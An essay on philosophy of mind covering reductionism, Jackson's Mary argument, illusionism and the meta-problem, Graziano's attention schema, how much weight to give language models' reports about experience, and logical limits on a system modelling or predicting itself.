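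*Hand vs. Fingers* includes a joke in which scientists measure the forces that the fingers, thumb and palm exert on a cup, find no other force, and conclude that the hand exerts none. The mistake is obvious because anyone who pictures the fingers, thumb and palm in place is already picturing a hand. But someone who knew hands and fingers only as dots on separate scanners could imagine the hand moving away from its fingers. Yudkowsky thinks that people who imagine minds separate from brains are in this position. People can imagine impossible things, such as 235,757 being a prime number when it equals 431 × 547.

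Yudkowsky also distinguishes explaining a thing from explaining it away. Keats complained in *Lamia* that philosophy would empty the mine of gnomes and unweave the rainbow. Yudkowsky answers in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* that there were never any gnomes, but the rainbow is still there. If neuroscientists trace Anna's belief that she is wearing socks from the socks through her eyes to her brain, they have given her no reason to doubt the belief.

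This is a good answer to the fear that reductionism abolishes minds, but the 747 example does not settle the disputes about reduction. A non-reductive physicalist can agree that a particular plane is nothing more than its particles while denying that being a wing is a physical kind, since wings can be made of aluminium or feathers. Reduction also does not imply that only the lowest level is real. If a hand is identical to fingers, thumb and palm in a certain arrangement, it is exactly as real as they are.

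Yudkowsky does not think it is enough to assert an identity. In *Angry Atoms*, he asks how atoms that behave like little billiard balls could make someone plot revenge. A hunter-gatherer would think this gap impossible to cross. But a programmer who has written a chess program knows how a mechanism can list possible moves, work out the replies and choose the best result, so she can see roughly how matter could make plans. Yudkowsky advises relying on science to close such gaps and distrusting how one's own mind looks from the inside. However, he restricts the example to angry behaviour and sets aside the experience of anger, which is what most contemporary dualists think physics cannot explain.

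### Emergentists and dualists

Emergentists believe that levels exist in the world as well as in models of it. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in 1925 that a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave separately and in other combinations. He believed that new laws apply when matter is arranged in certain ways. Smart found such laws unbelievable, but whether they exist is partly a factual question. If emergent mental properties affect the brain, a brain simulation that used only laws learned from simpler systems would eventually predict the brain's behaviour wrongly. Nobody can yet run such a simulation. Chemistry was one of Broad's main examples, and within a few years physicists had begun to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics. This weakened the case for emergence in general, though it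 did not prove that physics would also explain minds.

David Chalmers, a property dualist, expects physical science to explain everything the brain does but to leave out experience. He thinks scientists should add basic laws connecting experience to physical processes, much as nineteenth-century physicists accepted electric charge as basic when mechanics could not explain it. He therefore accepts the danglers that Smart could not believe in. In his view, people know about experience from their own case. They did not invent it to explain something else, as they invented gnomes, and nobody would have inferred it from physics alone. So a theory that omits experience is simpler only because it ignores evidence.

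Dualists who think that the mind acts on the brain reject the second premise of Kim's argument. They can say that Anna's pain moves her hand, but they then have to expect physical events in the brain that no physical cause fully explains. Physiologists have found no sign of such events, although they have not traced every cause in a working brain.

A physicalist can agree with Chalmers that experience is real and that people know of it through introspection. They disagree about whether introspection also shows that experience is something over and above the physical. Smart thought it leaves that question open.

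### Current opinion and the brain evidence

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32% towards non-physicalism. In the 2009 survey, which covered a narrower group, the figures were about 56% and 27%. Physicalists do not all accept Smart's identity theory. On the 2020 question about consciousness in particular, 33% of respondents favoured functionalism, 22% dualism and 13% the identity theory.

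Smart admitted in 1959 that he did not know what distinguishes the brain processes that are experiences from those that are not. Neuroscientists still disagree. In April 2025, the Cogitate Consortium reported an experiment with 256 participants that tested two leading theories. Global workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and they predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared. Integrated information theorists hold that consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a system affect one another, and they predicted sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex. The researchers found little sign of the burst and did not find the synchrony.

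A separate dispute that year concerned the use of introspection to build such theories. Integrated information theorists start from features that they think every experience has for its subject, such as unity, and infer what the physical basis of experience must be like. About a hundred researchers argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that the theory's core claims could not be tested. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and his colleagues defended starting from experience in their reply. Place's warning about the green after-image applies to their method. An experience can seem unified even if the brain process is not unified in any corresponding way, so the inference needs support beyond how the experience seems.

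## Mary the colour scientist and what experience seems to reveal

The best-known argument against physicalism concerns a scientist called Mary, who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. She learns about the world from a black-and-white television, specialises in the neurophysiology of vision, and comes to know everything physical that happens when people see a ripe tomato and call it red. Then someone lets her out and she sees a tomato for herself. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, who invented her, thought it obvious that she would learn something. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, argued roughly as follows:

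1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a fact about colour vision, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So at least one fact about colour vision is not a physical fact.
4. If physicalism were true, there would be no such fact. So physicalism is false.

Qualia are the subjective qualities of experience. Kind's *Qualia* (2026) gives the examples of stubbing a toe and sipping freshly brewed coffee, each of which has a distinctive feel. Jackson used "physical" broadly, so Mary's physical knowledge includes what causes each brain state and what it causes in turn. A functionalist therefore cannot object that she has overlooked the role that seeing red plays in people's behaviour.

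C. D. Broad had made a similar argument in 1925, imagining an archangel who knew everything about the structure of ammonia but not how it smells. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* points out that a physicalist could simply insist that the archangel would know the smell. Anyone who says the same about Mary must explain why she seems to learn something when she leaves the room.

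In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) argued that the problem for physicalists is what Mary learns about other people after her release. All the time she was studying their brains, their experiences had a feature that was conspicuous to them and hidden from her. Her own experience of red is not the problem, since she had never had one before her release and there was nothing about it to know. Jackson also denied that she had merely failed to think hard enough. If that were so, she would leave the room annoyed with herself for not having worked it out earlier, which he found very hard to believe.

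Paul Churchland objected that the argument would refute dualism too. A dualist could lecture Mary about qualia over her black-and-white television for years, and she would still learn something when she saw the tomato. Jackson replied that such lectures would leave out much of what dualists believe in, whereas nobody needs a colour television to learn physics. Jackson was assuming that a lecturer can put every physical fact into words. Some philosophers deny this. They think physics describes only how things are arranged and how they change, and that matter also has an inner nature that no lecture conveys.

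### A gap in explanation and a gap in the world

Jackson drew on Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel who wrote about temperature). In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel proposed that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. He chose bats because most of them perceive the world by sonar, listening for echoes of their own cries, and humans have no sense like it. Nagel thought people could understand what this is like only from a bat's point of view, while physical facts can be understood from any point of view. He thought nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false.

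Jackson did not want his argument to depend on the limits of human imagination, because physicalism is not a theory about what people can imagine. His other character, Fred, sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Physiologists could learn all about Fred's eyes and brain without learning what the extra colour is like. Jackson thought it unfair to expect information to turn them into Fred, since no amount could. He objected only that physics leaves out a property of Fred's experience.

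In 1983 Joseph Levine named the problem the explanatory gap. Once physicists have explained how moving molecules do everything that heat does, nothing about heat is left to explain. Neuroscientists might explain in the same way how certain neurons make people wince and pull their hands away, but they could still ask why the firing of those neurons hurts, or feels like anything. Levine thought this showed a limit to what people can explain, but he did not conclude that pain is non-physical.

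Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, writes *P* for the complete physical truth about the universe and *Q* for some truth about experience. There is a gap in knowledge if nobody, however clever, could deduce *Q* from *P*. That also leaves a gap in explanation, because it is hard to see how *P* could fully explain something that cannot be deduced from it. There is a gap in the world if *P* could have been true while *Q* was false. Mary's case is evidence for the gap in knowledge, but physicalism is false only if there is a gap in the world.

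Many physicalists accept the gap in knowledge and compare it to the case of water. If H₂O covers most of the planet, then water necessarily does too, because water is H₂O, yet nobody could deduce this by reasoning alone. Jackson answered in 1995 that the deduction fails only because the premise leaves out some of the physical facts. Once we add that H₂O is the clear, nearly tasteless liquid that fills the lakes, the conclusion follows. Mary already knows all the physical facts, so if experience were like water, she should be able to deduce what red looks like. Not everyone accepts this argument, but it has led physicalists to look for something special about experience, or about how people think of it.

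### Whether Mary learns a fact

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, suspected that we underestimate what complete knowledge would do for Mary. Suppose her captors try to trick her by handing her a blue banana. She could scan her own brain, see that it is in the same state as other people's brains when they look at blue things, and recognise the trick. But Mary would be using the scanner to identify an experience she was already having, whereas Jackson denied that she could know what the experience would be like before she had it.

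In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, David Lewis (1983) conceded that no chemistry lesson will teach anyone what Vegemite tastes like, but he denied that tasting it provides any information. Laurence Nemirow had developed the same reply earlier. In their view, knowing what an experience is like means having certain abilities, which Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, lists as remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

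Lewis compared people to a machine with two parts. One part stores facts and reasons with them. The other makes a template of each pattern it encounters and uses it to recognise that pattern later. Even with a full description of a pattern it had never encountered, the machine could not recognise that pattern at a glance, because nothing in it turns descriptions into templates. In Lewis's words, "it lacks an ability but it doesn't lack information". Such a machine is plainly possible, so an encounter can provide a new ability without providing new information.

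Jackson replied that Mary might recall a lecture about scepticism and wonder whether other people's experiences of tomatoes are like hers. Her abilities stay the same while she wonders, so she must be wondering about a fact. Lewis could say that she is wondering whether other people are in the same state as she is, which a brain scan would tell her. Brian Loar raised a difficult problem about language. Mary can reason, "If seeing red is like *this*, then it isn't like *that*." An "if" clause states a possible fact, and it is hard to see how it could express an ability.

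The abilities can also be missing when the knowledge seems to be present. Someone looking at one exact shade of red knows what it is like to see it, but a minute later she may be unable to imagine that shade or pick it out from similar ones on a paint chart. In *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, Nanay tries to repair the theory by replacing the abilities to imagine and recognise with the ability to distinguish having or imagining one experience from having or imagining any other. The revised theory handles the paint chart example better than it handles Loar's sentence.

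### Old fact, new way of thinking of it

Many physicalists think that when Mary first sees red, she gains a new way of thinking about something she already knew about. An American historian might likewise know that Independence Day is the fourth of July but lose track of the date. When she looks at a calendar and thinks "Independence Day is today", she learns something, but nothing new about the holiday. She can now think of a day she already knew about as *today*. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain process that occurs when people see red, and now she can also think of it as *this* experience.

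Philosophers call such ways of thinking phenomenal concepts. Loar compared them to the concept someone has who can recognise a kind of cactus on sight, as "one of those", without knowing any botany. David Papineau suggested that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to, much as quotation marks contain a word. The key feature of these concepts in Carruthers and Veillet's *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* is that they are isolated, meaning that no physical description logically implies that one of them applies. If so, Mary could not have worked out in her room what red is like, and however much neuroscientists explained, people could still think "all that might be true without *this*". We should then expect an explanatory gap even if physicalism were true.

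Chalmers, who argues in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* that Jackson's argument is basically sound, calls this perhaps the most attractive reply open to a physicalist. His objection uses zombies. In philosophy a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience at all. Most physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts agree that we can coherently imagine zombies, although they think zombies are impossible. Chalmers asks whether we can also imagine them without the special feature of human concepts that is supposed to explain the gap:

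- If we can, then physical facts do not explain why people have that feature, and there is a new explanatory gap in place of the old one.
- If we cannot, then zombies have the feature too. But a zombie Mary who left her room would not learn what the real Mary learns, because she would have no experience to learn about. So the feature does not explain what Mary learns.

Carruthers and Veillet reply that zombies would be in the same position as we are, in Chalmers's sense. He counts two people as in the same position if their corresponding beliefs are equally true and justified, even if the beliefs are about different things. Katalin Balog had suggested that when a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so the zombie speaks truly. Chalmers finds this implausible. He imagines two zombies arguing about whether consciousness exists, and thinks the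 one who denies it would be right.

Neither side can examine a zombie to check, but a zombie Mary would be physically identical to the real one, so she would also gasp at the tomato and tell everyone that physics had left something out. If isolated concepts explain why she says this, they also explain why we do, and the physicalist has then explained everything people say about the gap. Chalmers's remaining evidence is that the real Mary knows something her double does not, and he can be sure of that only if he can trust what he seems to learn about his own experience through introspection.

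### Why Jackson changed his mind

In 1982 Jackson believed that qualia have no effects on the physical world. He thought that brain processes produce both the hurtfulness of pain and the cry of "it hurts", just as a cinema projector produces both the image of a fist and the image of a head jerking back, though the fist seems to move the head. This spared him from having to say that qualia affect neurons, but it meant that what red is like plays no part in causing Mary's gasp.

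By 1998 Jackson had decided that this was fatal. *Postscript on Qualia* recommends not holding opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Only physical causes lead Mary to learn what red is like, so she has no good reason to conclude that red is anything more than physical. Jackson had once answered such worries by pointing out that a report in one newspaper can be evidence for a similar report in another without having caused it. He now noticed that readers trust this inference only because they know that the same event led to both reports, and they know this through the effects newspapers have had on them.

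Jackson also had to explain why Mary seems to learn something non-physical. Finding out how one thing affects others usually takes work. To learn that a drug slows a disease, for example, someone has to combine a lot of evidence. Jackson suggested that sensory experience gives people this complicated kind of information in an instant. Because it arrives as easily as the information that something is round, they take it for information about an inner quality. They can't find any such quality in physics, so they conclude that it isn't physical.

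The maxim works against the dualism Jackson used to hold, but a dualist who thinks qualia act on the brain will deny that Mary's new belief has purely physical causes. Jackson dismisses that view in a four-word parenthesis. His account of the mistake is more interesting, though he offers it as a suggestion and cites no experiment. He later agreed with Lewis about what Mary gains.

### What introspection would have to reveal

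Mary is hypothetical, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on introspection observes, we judge whether she learns a new fact by imagining ourselves in her place and considering what we would know on leaving the room. The argument therefore relies on introspection, even though Mary's studies do not.

Jackson's argument relies heavily on introspection. If seeing red and attending to the experience gives Mary only a means of recognising it, then she has a new way of picking out a brain process she had already described, which is compatible with physicalism. Jackson's conclusion follows only if attending to the experience shows her something about what it is in itself that is missing from her physics. The extreme form of this claim is that having an experience reveals its whole nature. Daniel Stoljar examines that idea in *The Argument from Revelation*. In *Lewis on Materialism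 and Experience*, he notes that Lewis's account of experience depends on rejecting a similar claim, which Lewis called the identification thesis.

The explanatory gap also depends on the premise. People feel that neuroscience leaves out the hurtfulness of pain because they think they already know what hurtfulness is and can see that no set of facts about neurons would amount to it. Smart, who defended the identity theory, thought people knew only that one pain is like another.

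The premise has some support. If Kripke was right that anything that feels like pain is pain, there seems to be no hidden nature behind the feeling that we could miss through introspection, so the feeling is probably essential to pain. But someone might know the feeling perfectly well without knowing what it consists of, so she may not be able to tell whether it is physical.

### Illusionism and the meta-problem

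Illusionists think introspection misleads people about whether qualia exist, not just about what they are like. According to Keith Frankish, a British philosopher who gave the view its name in 2016, experiences have no private, indescribable, non-physical qualities, but introspection represents them as if they did. Illusionists accept that people feel pain, if that means being in a state that hurts enough to make them complain and take aspirin, but they deny that the state has the extra quality Mary was supposed to discover. Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which make the computer easier to use by hiding nearly everything about how it works.

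Dennett describes two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy the brand they used to love. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same as ever but he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that he still likes the old taste but the coffee no longer gives it to him. Dennett asks how either man could know by introspection alone whether the way the coffee tastes to him has changed or only his preference. If qualia were as plain to their owners as philosophers have supposed, the tasters should be able to tell easily. But they are comparing today's coffee with coffee they drank years ago, so the difficulty may come from their memories.

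An illusionist still has to explain why almost everyone falls for the illusion. Chalmers, who thinks that experience is real and not physical, believes that he and his opponents should work on this together. In *The meta-problem of consciousness* (2018), he distinguishes the hard problem of why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience from the meta-problem of why people think there is a hard problem. When a philosopher says that consciousness is baffling, her speech is physical behaviour, and neuroscientists should be able to explain it in the ordinary way even if they can't explain experience. *The Meta-Problem* (2018), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, remarks that for sceptics about experience, solving the meta-problem is a natural piece of tidying up.

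There are already several proposals. Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* quotes one from Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson, who think of the brain as a device that guesses at the causes of its sensory input. They argue that such a device could come to treat some guesses, intermediate between raw input and conclusions about the world, as especially certain, and then find those states puzzling. Papineau agrees with Chalmers that explaining the puzzlement is the key, but thinks ordinary physicalism can explain it without illusionism.

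Explaining the puzzlement without mentioning experience would not necessarily show that experience is an illusion. If we can fully explain why people believe in ghosts without mentioning ghosts, we have good reason to stop believing in them. But a physiologist can explain why Anna believes she has a headache by describing her neurons, and if the headache is a process in those neurons, the physiologist has described it under another name. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that supporters of every main position on consciousness can explain in their own terms why people report a problem, and that nobody can choose between these explanations without already having taken a side. That seems right about the most general explanations, but if we knew the detailed mechanism, we would at least know what the reports depend on.

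### The attention schema

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, tells the story of a psychiatric patient who was certain that he had a squirrel in his head. Anyone trying to help this man would ask how his brain produced the belief, not how it produced a squirrel. Graziano recommends approaching consciousness the same way, by asking how the brain produces the belief that we have it.

Graziano's theory starts with how the brain controls the body. To move an arm accurately, the brain keeps a rough model of where the arm is and how it is likely to swing. The model leaves out the muscle fibres, which is why people can reach for a cup without knowing any anatomy. The brain also has to control attention, the process by which it handles some signals more fully than others. Graziano thinks it keeps a model of attention for the same reason, and he calls this model the attention schema.

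Suppose Anna looks at an apple. Her visual system represents the apple as round and red, and these signals outcompete signals about the table and the wall. Her attention schema represents this competition but leaves out neurons and signals, because she does not need those details to decide where to look next. It describes only a self that has somehow taken hold of the apple, using something inside her that has no weight or parts. When a friend asks whether she is conscious of the apple, her answer can draw only on this schema for information about her attention. She therefore says that she has an awareness of the apple, and that this awareness is inside her and does not seem physical. Her report accurately reflects the schema, but the schema is a simplification.

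Some evidence supports parts of this theory. In 2016 Taylor Webb, Hope Kean and Graziano showed people images masked so that the viewers were sometimes unaware of them. The images attracted attention either way, but attention was less stable when people were unaware, as one might expect if awareness helps to control it. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained an artificial agent to catch a falling ball using a movable window of attention. The agent did well with a model of its own attention and badly without one. These results suggest that such a model is useful, but they do not show that people's talk about consciousness comes from it. The theory is also more helpful for explaining why awareness seems like an invisible grasp than why red looks the way it does.

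Realists about experience, such as John Searle and Galen Strawson, think the whole approach fails because an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water, and that bent look is an experience. Likewise, if it seems to Anna that she is in pain, then she is in a state that seems some way to her, and that is all realists mean by experience.

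Frankish replies that "seems" can mean that the brain represents something as being so and disposes the person to judge that it is, without any felt appearance. The patient could be sure he had a squirrel without having an inner picture of one. This answers the charge of contradiction, but the view is still hard to believe. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only about 5% of philosophers favoured eliminativism about consciousness, the option closest to illusionism. The mistakes about experience that psychologists have found give illusionists little support, because being wrong about how much detail we see or whether we think in words is very different from being wrong that anything feels like anything.

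### When a language model answers the question

Language models also produce statements about experience, and part of the meta-problem is easy to answer in their case. People have written a great deal about how coffee tastes, how grief feels and why consciousness is mysterious. A network trained to predict such text will produce more of it, whether or not the network has any experience. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but we have separate reasons to think that other people are conscious, such as the similarity of their brains to ours. Those reasons do not apply to a language model.

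Developers can also train a model to answer "no". A report is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely if one hypothesis is true than if the other is:

odds after a "yes" = odds before × (chance of "yes" if the model has experiences ÷ chance of "yes" if it has none)

If imitation of human text would produce a "yes" in either case, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The same is true of a "no" from a model whose developers rewarded it for saying no.

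In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) used 4,595 conversations to measure how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. Each model had to name the writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, respond to it, then describe what its thinking had been like and rate that thinking on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional". A language model classified the answers. Models denied having preferences at the start in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience at the end in 18%.

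Denial rates varied widely around these averages. Eighty-four of the models gave denials in no more than a quarter of conversations at either stage, while models in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family gave them in 82% to 95% at both stages. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5% at the start to 85% in the final survey, and Meta's Llama models hardly ever gave denials. Such large differences between developers suggest that the answers depend heavily on training, and they fit less well with DeTure's statement that the major laboratories have reached a quiet consensus that models should deny experience.

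DeTure, who credits Anthropic's model Claude as a co-author, goes further and describes the denials as trained misrepresentation. DeTure thinks a model contradicts itself when it disclaims preferences and then picks a story about "the pause between heartbeats". But the instructions asked it to pick something, and a model can supply a favourite prompt as easily as a favourite colour for a character in a novel. The final survey also cited research on introspection in language models and presented honest self-report as the aim, which may have encouraged some models to play along. DeTure acknowledges that nobody knows the right answers and that the study measures whether a model's statements are coherent, not whether they are true. Researchers could test the worry about honesty by training a model to deny experience, or to stop denying it, and checking whether its reports about unrelated matters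 became less accurate.

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). But Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues in the same report that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

In 2023, Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed making such statements more informative by training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as how they would respond to a given request. If the models' answers were accurate, even on new kinds of question, researchers could then ask about experience and compare the answers with what they find inside the network. Other researchers have since begun to alter models' internal states and test what the models report. But a model might learn to report its own confidence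 very accurately and still repeat what people say when asked about feelings, and no one could check whether that answer was right.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggested instead that researchers keep a system from learning anything people have said about consciousness, then see whether it developed the idea by itself. For a language model, this would mean removing every reference to inner life from the training text, including most novels and much everyday writing, such as restaurant reviews. If the model still produced questions about why physics leaves something out, imitation would no longer explain them. Chalmers could take them as a sign of experience, and Graziano as a sign that the model had an attention schema.

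## Whether a system can contain a complete model of itself

Graziano's attention schema leaves out nearly everything about how the brain works. Other self-models could include more, but several philosophers and mathematicians have argued that none could be complete. They have used "complete" to mean either a model that copies every detail of a system or one that correctly predicts everything the system will do.

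### A map of England on English soil

In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined smoothing a patch of English ground and drawing a perfect map of England on it. The map has to show every marking on the surface of England, including the map itself. It must therefore contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a smaller one still, and so on without end. If the series stopped, the map would be incomplete. An ordinary map avoids this problem because it resembles the country only roughly. According to John Durham Peters (2008), in *Resemblance made absolutely exact*, readers of Jorge Luis Borges know Royce best for this example.

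Real ground is made of atoms, so the series would soon stop. If England is 600 kilometres long and the scale is 1:1000, the first map is 600 metres long, the second is 60 centimetres, and the fifth is only a few atoms across.

Royce connected the example with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity. A collection is infinite if its members can be paired, one to one, with only some of those members. The whole numbers are infinite because each number *n* can be paired with the even number 2*n*. A collection of ten coins is finite because the ten cannot be paired this way with any smaller group of them. Dedekind thought that his own possible thoughts were infinite, since each thought could be paired with another, the thought that he could think it. Royce agreed that a self "in its complete expression" would be infinite in this way, but he did not extend the claim to people's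 actual mental life from moment to moment. If a brain has finitely many parts, no smaller portion of it can contain a separate counterpart for every part of the whole.

A system that cannot hold a copy of its every detail may still hold a description of itself, because a description can be much shorter than a copy. Royce's map-maker could write on the map, "Repeat this whole picture here at a thousandth of the size," and so describe the endless series of maps within maps in one line. This works because the series is regular, but most things are less regular. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million binary digits have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. How much of a system can fit into a description stored inside it therefore depends on how regular the system is.

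### Programs that contain their own text

A description can also be indirect. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who obeys the instruction writes the quoted words, then writes them again inside quotation marks, which reproduces the complete instruction. The instruction contains a copy of only its first half. It needs no copy of its second half, because the reader can produce that by putting the first half in quotation marks, so Royce's regress never starts.

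Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. The second line replaces `%r` in the template with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. Outside the quoted copy, `\n` prints as a new line and `%%` prints as `%`, so the program prints exactly these two lines.

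In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can do more with their own text than print it. According to his recursion theorem, for any computable function *f* of two inputs there is a program *e* such that, for every input *y*,

*e*(*y*) = *f*(*e*, *y*)

For any task that a computer can carry out on a program's text and some further input, there is a program that carries out that task on its own text and the further input. For example, one program could count its own letters, and another could search itself for a word that the user types in. The proof uses the same trick as the quine. Let *s*(*p*, *q*) be the program that results from writing the text *q* into program *p* as its first input.

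1. Write a program *r* that takes inputs *x* and *y* and computes *f*(*s*(*x*, *x*), *y*).
2. Let *e* be *s*(*r*, *r*), which is *r* with its own text written in as the first input.
3. Then *e*(*y*) = *r*(*r*, *y*) = *f*(*s*(*r*, *r*), *y*) = *f*(*e*, *y*).

So a program can contain a complete description of its own text. But while the program runs, its text stays the same and the contents of its memory change. A complete copy of those contents needs extra room and is out of date by the time it is finished. When a laptop hibernates, for example, it copies its whole working memory to its disk. The copy leaves out the disk and shows the memory as it was a moment earlier. Mill described a similar delay in introspection when he answered Comte that people could study a thought just after having it.

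### The contrarian program

A program with its own text might still be unable to work out what it will do. Suppose a programmer had written a perfect predictor *P*, which reads the text of any program and always answers correctly whether that program will print "1". The recursion theorem would then let her write a contrarian program *D* that does the following:

1. Obtain the text of *D*.
2. Run *P* on that text.
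3. If *P* answers "yes", print "0". If *P* answers "no", print "1".

Suppose a program *P* could correctly predict what any program will print. We could then write a program *D* that runs *P* to predict whether *D* itself will print "1", and then does the opposite. If *P* outputs "yes", *D* prints "0", and if *P* outputs "no", *D* prints "1". *P* is wrong in both cases, so there is no perfect predictor. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop.

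The most obvious way to predict what a program will do is to run it. If *P* works like this, then *D* starts a copy of itself, which starts another copy, and none of them ever prints anything. A predictor could instead stop after a million steps and output "don't know". It would avoid mistakes, but it would not be perfect because it would sometimes fail to give a prediction.

The proof rules out only a single predictor that gives a correct answer for every program. A program can still predict that it will print "1" and then print "1". Another program can predict *D* by finding out what *P* answers and reversing it, though a programmer could then write a new contrarian program that this predictor would get wrong.

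### Popper's predictor inside the world

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object could calculate the whole future. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine attempting this from inside the world could not predict its own future, even under classical physics, where quantum chance plays no part.

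Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes Popper as finding a logical and a physical obstacle to prediction. The logical obstacle came from Gödel's theorem that some formal systems leave certain statements undecided. The physical obstacle arises when another system learns about the predictor. Its behavior then depends on the predictor's, so the predictor would have to predict itself to predict the other system.

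In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) illustrates the difficulty with a box that has a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. The box is deterministic, and anyone with a little knowledge of electronics could build it, yet no predictor that has to reveal its prediction to the box can be right. A predictor that keeps its prediction secret can be right, and so can a bystander who sees which prediction goes in.

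Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic. This follows from his definition of "scientific" determinism, which requires that a predictor inside the world could calculate everything in advance. It does not follow if determinism means only that the past and the laws of nature allow just one future. Ismael explains how that could be true even if no one inside the world could calculate the future. A list of past events fixes what happens next only if it is complete, and an observer inside the world can never be sure that it is. For example, light now on its way from a distant star may affect Anna's window tomorrow, but nobody at the window can know about it today because nothing travels faster than light.

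Philosophers still disagree about where the difficulty comes from. In 2010 Rummens and Cuypers argued that it arises only if the predictor is part of the world, the predicted system learns the prediction, and the system then acts against it. Gijsbers replied that the system need not be told the prediction if it can carry out the predictor's calculation itself, as the contrarian program does. He thought such a system would defeat even a disembodied predictor that used the same method. Rummens answered in 2024 that such a system is an artificial piece of mathematics with no bearing on people. Gijsbers is right about the logic, but his contrarian would need enough time and memory to calculate the future of a world that includes itself, whereas a diner who wants to prove a friend wrong can hear the friend's prediction and order something else.

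### MacKay: a prediction and the person who believes it

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay asked in 1960 what a prediction means for the person it is about. He assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork. Suppose a scientist records the state of Anna's brain without disturbing it and calculates that she will rent a particular flat. If Anna reads the calculation and believes it, her brain changes and is no longer in the state the scientist recorded. The prediction may be correct as long as Anna does not see it, but that gives her no reason to think she must accept the prediction.

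The scientist could try to adjust the prediction for the effect of telling Anna. MacKay replied that the new prediction describes a brain that believes it. It may be correct if Anna believes it, but if she does not, it describes her brain wrongly, and she makes no mistake by rejecting it. He concluded that no complete description of her brain can be one she would be right to accept and wrong to reject.

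This argument assumes that beliefs are physically present in the brain and that the description is detailed enough to include them. It does not rule out the scientist knowing exactly what Anna will do, or Anna predicting her own choice without a full description of her brain. Takács infers from MacKay's premises that people can never calculate their own future decisions with certainty, because learning the result changes the brain. But a change in the brain need not change the decision. Someone who realises she is about to order paella usually still orders it.

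Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, objects to MacKay's claim that a prediction cannot take account of its subject's learning it, since engineers already have mathematical methods for systems that respond to their own outputs. An election forecast shows how a prediction can allow for its own effect. Suppose that voters like an underdog, so that when a pollster announces that a candidate will get *x*% of the vote, the candidate actually gets

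*g*(*x*) = 66 − 0.2*x*

If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 54%, but if she announces 55%, the candidate gets 55%. A self-consistent forecast like this exists whenever the result changes smoothly with the announcement, because the graph of *g* must cross the line *g*(*x*) = *x* somewhere. The box with two lights has none because it jumps from one outcome to the other. Wolpert's objection therefore refutes the general claim that predictions cannot allow for their own effects, but it does not refute MacKay's point about what Anna would be wrong to reject.

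### Breuer: an instrument inside what it measures

Popper and MacKay were concerned with the future, but knowledge of the present is also limited. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. His result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes.

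Suppose a box contains a dial with ten positions and a switch that can be up or down. The box has twenty possible states but the dial has only ten readings, so whatever the readings mean, at least one must correspond to more than one state of the box. A larger dial would not help, because the number of states of the box would grow with it. The same problem arises for an instrument with infinitely many readings if two states of the whole system differ only outside the instrument.

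The argument assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the instrument stays the same. If a wire connected the switch to the dial so that each position of the dial allowed only one position of the switch, the dial would reveal the state of the whole box. Even without the wire, an instrument inside the box can measure the switch perfectly, and an instrument outside can measure both the switch and the dial. Armstrong's scanner, one part of the brain that observes another, is therefore possible, but it could distinguish every state of the whole brain only if its own state fixed the state of the rest of the brain.

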